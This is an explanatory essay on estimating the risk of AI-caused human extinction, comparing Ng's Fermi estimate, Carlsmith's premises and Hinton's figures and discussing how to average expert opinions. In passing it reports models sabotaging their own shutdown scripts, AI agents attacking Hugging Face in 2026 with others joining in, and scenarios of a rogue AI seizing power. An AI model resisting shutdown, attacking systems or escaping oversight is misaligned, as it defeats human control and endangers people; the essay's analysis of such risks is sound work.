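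A reader who accepts all of this might give the two converts a combined ratio of 6 and treat the four dissenters as independent. If each dissent has a ratio of 1/3, her estimate falls from 5 percent to 0.4 percent. That is probably too severe, since Ng said only that he couldn't see a route to extinction and Mitchell spoke only about the foreseeable future. If each dissent has a ratio of 2/3 instead, her estimate barely changes, rising to 5.9 percent.

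She would also be comparing two warners with four dissenters only because she happened to start with those names. Russell, Norvig and Barto belong on the list as much as Bender or Ng, and adding each of them would raise the number again. The AI Impacts surveys have many faults, but they avoid this one because Grace and her colleagues decided whom to ask before they knew anyone's answers.

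## Putting numbers on the disagreement

Most of the dissenters have never said how unlikely they think extinction is. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01 percent is quoted without a supporting calculation. Andrew Ng gave a calculation in his written statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum of 6 December 2023, and put the chance that an AI takeover would wipe out humanity within 100 years at one in ten million.

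### Ng's three steps

Ng wanted people to assess such dangers with Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from simple guesses. The estimator lists the steps that a catastrophe requires, gives each a probability, and multiplies them. His example has three steps:

1. One of the world's leading AI systems adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity. For instance, people ask it to reduce carbon emissions and it decides that removing the people is the best way. Ng gives this less than 0.1 percent, because today's systems already know that we want them to obey the law and avoid harm.
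2. No other leading AI system notices and raises the alarm or stops it. He gives this less than 1 percent.
3. The rogue system gains the means to kill everyone, perhaps through nuclear weapons or by manipulating the people who control them. He gives this less than 1 percent too, since killing every human would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable.

$$0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0000001$$

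Ng warned that the calculation was hypothetical, meant to illustrate the method rather than give a definitive answer, and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable. He still believed that the risk of this scenario was "vanishingly small". People who cite his estimate tend to leave out the warning. In September 2026, Constantin wrote that Ng had put the odds of AI causing human extinction at roughly one in ten million, without mentioning that he had considered only one scenario.

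He also said that a risk of this size would lead to extinction about once in a billion years. That is true only if every century is equally dangerous, and the century in which people first build machines smarter than themselves could easily be the worst.

Ng offered this method as an alternative to "taking the average of people's opinions". He argued that people overestimate very unlikely disasters, and if so, averaging their estimates preserves the mistake. Suppose the true risk is one in a million, 99 experts answer zero, and one answers 10 percent. The average is 0.1 percent, a thousand times too high. This is a good objection, but Ng's three probabilities are also opinions, and he labels each "my estimate". He seems to have known that this wasn't enough, because he asked the Senate to pay government agencies to estimate the probabilities properly.

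### Testing the steps

Anyone who multiplies probabilities like this has to estimate each one assuming the earlier steps have already happened. Ng justifies the second figure by saying that companies, universities and society are getting better at identifying AI risks, which describes the world today. But he needs to estimate it for a world where a leading system has already adopted a murderous goal. In that world, the training he relied on in the first step has failed at least once, and other leading systems have probably had similar training.

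Let *s* be the probability that the other systems share the fault and therefore raise no alarm. If Ng's 1 percent applies only when they don't share it, the probability for the second step becomes

$$s + (1 - s) \times 0.01$$

With *s* at 10 percent, the result is about 11 percent, or 11 times Ng's limit. Shared faults are quite plausible. In Palisade Research's shutdown experiments, models from OpenAI, Google and xAI all sometimes sabotaged the script that would have switched them off.

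Ng could reply that leading systems will differ more in future, but that would create more separate chances for one of them to go wrong. If companies release 20 leading systems a year, there will be 2,000 in a century. If their faults are independent, each system can have only about a one in two million chance of adopting such a goal for the total risk to stay at 0.1 percent.

The third step also depends on the earlier ones. A system that every other leading AI had failed to notice would presumably be unusually capable or well hidden, and so more likely than most to get hold of the means. On the other hand, Ng's figures are upper limits, and he left out the chance that people might notice a rogue system even if every other AI missed it, which also favours his side.

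Ng also left out other routes to extinction. A person might use AI to kill as many people as possible, a less advanced system might cause extinction, or people might gradually hand over control to many systems without any of them going rogue. Ng discussed AI-made bioweapons separately and reported that most of the biologists he had asked thought they would remain hard to make, but he gave no probability. If any one of these routes had a chance of one in 10,000, the total risk would be at least that high, and his figure for a takeover would add little to it.

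The evidence from 2026 affects the first two steps. Ng's first step has two parts. A leading system has to pursue a harmful aim that nobody gave it, and that aim has to involve everyone's death. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did the first but had no goal resembling extinction. Suppose that in 2023 Ng had given the first part a probability of 2 percent and the second 5 percent, for a product of 0.1 percent. The attack showed that the first part can happen, so the product rises to 5 percent if the second part stays at 5 percent. The rise should be smaller if most unintended aims are as limited as the one in July, but anyone defending 0.1 percent now has to justify it entirely by the second part. On the second step, hundreds of agents joined the attack instead of stopping it, though they all came from one company and Ng was also counting on its rivals' systems.

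### How far the answer can move

The next table changes Ng's probabilities to higher ones that a thoughtful person might defend.

| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Risk of extinction | Compared with Ng's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million | the same |
| 0.1% | 30% | 1% | about 1 in 330,000 | 30 times |
| 10% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |
| 10% | 30% | 1% | about 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 times |
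| 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.3% | 30,000 times |

The last row matters even to a reader who thinks it is probably wrong. If she thinks Ng's numbers are 95 percent likely to be right and gives the last row the remaining 5 percent, her overall estimate is 0.015 percent, which is 1,500 times Ng's. Even a one in 30,000 chance that the last row is right would make her estimate twice his. To end up near one in ten million, she has to be almost certain that Ng's three guesses aren't badly wrong, not just think they are the best available.

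### Six steps that lead to 5 percent

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) used the same method two years before the warnings and got a very different answer. Joseph Carlsmith, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, would occur by 2070. He explicitly made each probability conditional on the earlier premises.

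| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, powerful AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
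| This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 percent.

A rough comparison suggests that Carlsmith and Ng disagree most about whether anyone could contain the trouble once it had started. Carlsmith's first four premises multiply to 13.5 percent and correspond to Ng's first step, at 0.1 percent, so his estimate of the chance that AI goes badly wrong is about 135 times higher. His fifth premise, at 40 percent, covers much the same ground as Ng's other two steps, which multiply to 0.01 percent, so his estimate there is 4,000 times higher.

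Some of that difference arises because they estimated different outcomes. Carlsmith's 5 percent covers humanity's permanent loss of power as well as extinction. He also had doubts about the figure. He wrote that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

Malo Bourgon, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took part in the same Senate forum as Ng. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he agreed that present systems posed no existential threat. But he said that if people develop smarter-than-human AI before solving the alignment problem, the "most likely outcome" is human extinction. He thought humanity was nowhere near solving that problem.

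Bourgon gave no number, but his claim is hard to reconcile with Ng's. If "most likely" means a probability of at least 50 percent, the total risk can be as low as one in ten million only if the chance of anybody building such a machine too early is at most one in five million. Ng doesn't argue that the chance is that small. He thinks the systems of 2023 were already good at avoiding accidental harm, so he presumably rejects Bourgon's view of how hard alignment is.

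### Do more steps force the answer down?

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, makes a well-known objection to estimates of this kind. Its main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50 percent chance at each, so his overall chance was at most about 2 percent. By late March Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

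Arbital suggests several reasons such products come out too low. People find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early steps happened. They overlook ways of reaching the outcome that skip a step. They also prefer middling probabilities, and someone who never gives any step more than 50 percent can't give more than 12.5 percent to an outcome with three steps, or more than 0.1 percent to one with ten. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by adding steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Bourgon's institute, called the method "doomed".

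The objections that apply to Ng's estimate are that its later steps depend on earlier ones and that it leaves out some routes to extinction. The number of steps doesn't explain why his answer is so low, since he has only three and Carlsmith's six give a result about half a million times higher. Ng also didn't choose middling probabilities.

Carlsmith discussed the objection himself and added an appendix that restates his argument with fewer premises. He also pointed out that a single direct guess can hide how many things have to happen. That seems right, but multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also raise the estimate of catastrophe. Suppose survival requires researchers to solve alignment in time, every developer to use the solution, and governments to stop anyone who doesn't. With a 90 percent chance of success at each step, the chance of survival is 73 percent, which leaves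 a 27 percent chance of catastrophe.

*Conditional Trees* uses a more careful version of the method. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled forecasters about which future events would change their estimates of the risk from AI, and produced 75 forecasting questions. They then had people judge how much the answer to each question would reveal about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. As the answers become known, people can check an estimate step by step, which nobody can do with Ng's three guesses.

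### What Hinton's numbers measure

Reports differ on what Hinton's estimate covers. The Guardian's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* (2024) reported a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades, and *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, from the Australian university QUT, repeats that version. For this estimate, the newspaper quoted only Hinton's percentages. ZME Science reports that he gave them on BBC Radio 4 when asked about a potential AI apocalypse, which is a vaguer outcome than extinction.

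His own estimate was above 50 percent before he lowered it to allow for other people's opinions. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes the unadjusted figure. In a CBS interview that Fortune reported, he warned of AI taking control of humans, an outcome people could survive.

| Estimate | Figure | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | about 5%, later above 10% | Existential catastrophe, including permanent loss of power | Until 2070 |
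| Ng, 2023 | 1 in 10 million | Extinction, in one scenario | 100 years |
| Bourgon, 2023 | "most likely" | Extinction, if smarter-than-human AI comes before alignment | None |
| Hinton, 2024, his own view | above 50% | "Existential threat" | None |
| Hinton, 2024, allowing for others | 10–20% | The same | None |
| Hinton, December 2024 | 10–20% | Extinction, as reported | 30 years |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10%, tentatively | AI kills everyone | 10 years |

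Hinton's 2026 estimate of a 10 percent risk per decade, if it stayed constant, would add up to 27 percent over 30 years. That is above his December 2024 range, although the newer estimate might appear slightly lower.

### Two ways to average

Suppose a reader has Ng's figure and another expert's estimate of 10 percent for the same outcome over the same period. The arithmetic mean adds the two probabilities and divides by two:

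$$\frac{0.0000001 + 0.1}{2} \approx 0.05$$

The other common rule is the geometric mean of the odds. She converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies them, and takes the square root:

$$\sqrt{0.0000001 \times 0.111} \approx 0.000105$$

This converts back to a probability of about 0.01 percent. She gets either 1 in 20 or about 1 in 9,500 from the same two experts, depending on the rule she uses.

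Adding another expert changes much less.

| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ng's figure and 10% | 5% | 0.01% |
| The same, with another expert at 10% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| The same two, with another expert at Ng's figure | 3.3% | 0.001% |
| Ng's figure raised to 0.1%, and 10% | 5.05% | 1% |

Adding a third expert changes the geometric mean about tenfold and the arithmetic mean by less than half. Switching from one mean to the other changes the answer nearly 500-fold because Ng's figure is so extreme. If two experts had said 5 and 10 percent, either mean would have been roughly 7 percent.

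*Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew's survey of such methods, concludes that no single rule suits every occasion. The arithmetic mean makes sense if the reader thinks one of the experts is roughly right but can't tell which. She then faces a 50 percent chance of a 10 percent risk, or 5 percent overall. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this rule and adds that it limits the damage an unreliable source can do. Even an estimate of one in a trillion would lower the mean no further than Ng's figure does.

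The post also shows that the geometric rule can give inconsistent probabilities. In its example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50 percent and the other two 25 percent. The rule gives every event 32.5 percent, so the total is 97.5 percent instead of 100.

People who prefer the geometric mean like how it handles new evidence. If both experts agree that some discovery makes extinction ten times more likely relative to survival, each multiplies their odds by ten, and the geometric mean also rises tenfold. The reader gets the same result whether she combines their estimates before or after the discovery. With the arithmetic mean, she gets 34 percent if she averages first and 26 percent if the experts apply the discovery first. Geometric averages also usually beat arithmetic ones on the forecasting site Metaculus, according to a reply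 to the post. But that comparison relies on questions with known answers, and there is no such record for extinction.

Two examples from the same discussion show why the matter can't be settled from the numbers alone. In the first, nine people say that a lottery ticket has a one in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1 percent, which makes the ticket look like a bargain, but the tenth person is wrong. In the second, the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people reason that any particular sequence is rare and answer one in 100 million. The tenth has found the sequence in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus and answers one in ten. The estimates are the same in both cases, but in the second the reader should listen to the tenth person.

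An expert who says 10 percent about AI could be like either of those two people. For this pair of estimates, though, the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. The geometric mean depends heavily on whether Ng's answer is one in a thousand or one in ten million, as the last row of the table shows, and he never claimed that kind of precision. But the arithmetic mean treats every very low estimate as practically zero, so the result is about half of the other expert's estimate. If that expert's 10 percent had no basis, the resulting 5 percent is no better founded.

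The choice of rule also matters. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used the geometric mean of the odds to calculate a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. The arithmetic mean would have been 9.7 percent.

Neither kind of average gives the right answer if the experts have independent evidence. If everyone starts at 50 percent and two experts who have made separate discoveries each come down to 25, their discoveries together justify 10 percent, which is lower than either expert's estimate. If everyone starts at 10 percent instead and both experts go up to 25, the right answer is 50.

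### When equals disagree

Philosophers have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which two people have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Elkin and Pettigrew retell David Christensen's example from 2007. Five friends split a restaurant bill equally after adding a 20 percent tip. One works out in her head that everyone owes $43, while another gets $45. Christensen thinks both should now give the two answers equal credence. She can't dismiss her friend's answer just because it conflicts with her own, since they disagree about whether her own is right.

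Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal weight view. If you thought beforehand that you and your friend were equally likely to be right, finding out that you disagree is no reason to favour your own view.

Thomas Kelly disagreed, arguing in 2005 that the two opinions cancel out and leave both people with the original evidence, in this case the bill. Whoever added it up correctly may keep her answer. By 2011 he had moved to a compromise and argued that a person should weigh the original evidence together with the fact that someone equally competent disagrees. Sometimes she should then change her mind a great deal, and sometimes hardly at all.

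If Hinton and Ng count as equals, Elga and Christensen would tell each to move his estimate of the risk toward the other's. Hinton did so when he lowered his from above 50 percent. Ng promised in 2023 to keep an open mind, but he has not published a higher figure. On Kelly's view, either man may keep his estimate if he has judged the evidence correctly, though neither can prove that he has.

A reader who isn't an expert needs different advice because she has no calculation of her own. Under the equal weight view, if she considers two experts equally reliable, she should give them the same weight. She still has to choose which average to use, since both allow equal weights, and Elkin and Pettigrew are unsure whether supporters of the view would accept both.

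Under Christensen's condition, she also shouldn't trust Ng less merely because one in ten million sounds absurd to her, or trust Hinton less merely because extinction sounds like science fiction. She can use evidence from outside the dispute, such as old forecasts and financial interests. Jennifer Lackey describes an exception. If a colleague insists that two plus two isn't four, you can fairly conclude that something is wrong with the colleague. That exception doesn't apply here, because nothing in the dispute over extinction is as certain as simple arithmetic.

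She has more freedom under Kelly's later view. She can see without technical training that a fault shared by several AI systems would undermine Ng's second step, and can therefore give his figure less weight. But she may have misunderstood the argument in a way that an expert would have spotted. She should be equally strict with the other side, and an estimate of 10 percent without any steps gives her nothing to check.

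### How small a risk is worth guarding against?

People who agree on a probability may still disagree about what to do. A simple rule is to take a precaution when its cost *C* is less than the harm it can be expected to prevent:

$$C < p \times f \times L$$

Here *p* is the probability of extinction, *f* is the share of that risk the precaution removes, and *L* is the loss if extinction happens. The table shows how high *p* must be before a precaution is worth its cost, with *f* set at a tenth. *L* includes only the 8 billion people now alive, valued at an assumed 10 million dollars each.

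| Cost of the precaution | Lowest risk of extinction that justifies it |
|---|---|
| 100 million dollars | 1 in 80 million |
| 1 trillion dollars | 1 in 8,000 |
| 100 trillion dollars | 1 in 80 |

Ng's figure justifies only the cheapest of these precautions. The geometric mean of 1 in 9,500 falls just short of justifying the trillion-dollar one, while the arithmetic mean of 5 percent justifies all three. The calculation favors precautions because it assumes that they work. A pause that only sent researchers to another country would remove none of the risk.

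Ng doesn't think a danger deserves action merely because nobody can rule it out. He told the Senate that he can't prove AI won't kill us all, any more than he can prove that our radio signals won't lead hostile aliens to Earth. He also wants any assessment to include the dangers that AI could reduce, such as pandemics and climate change. He thinks a precaution that delays AI could lead to more deaths than it prevents. But he did want the law to require more transparency from large companies.

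Bourgon would put the burden of proof on developers. He wants an international coalition whose members don't build smarter-than-human AI until there is a broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Until then, he would require licenses for the most advanced development and a register of powerful AI chips. These measures could be extremely expensive, but almost any expense would be justified if extinction really is the most likely result of going ahead.

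*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a forum discussion, makes the more modest case that nobody can reasonably put the chance of superintelligence arriving within five years below 1 percent. A critic replied that the chance in any given decade is far below 1 percent unless somebody produces evidence to the contrary. The two sides disagree about what to assume when evidence is lacking, and a cost-benefit formula can't settle that.

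The European Union has acted without agreeing on a probability. As Constantin points out, its AI Act lists loss of control among the risks of the most powerful models, in the same passage as the cyberattacks and weapons that Ng takes more seriously.

Even Ng and Bourgon agreed on one inexpensive precaution, giving more money to NIST, the American standards agency. Ng asked the Senate to increase funding for NIST and other agencies so that they could work out which AI disasters are realistic and how likely each one is. Bourgon suggested more NIST funding as one way to pay for research into testing models for dangerous capabilities.
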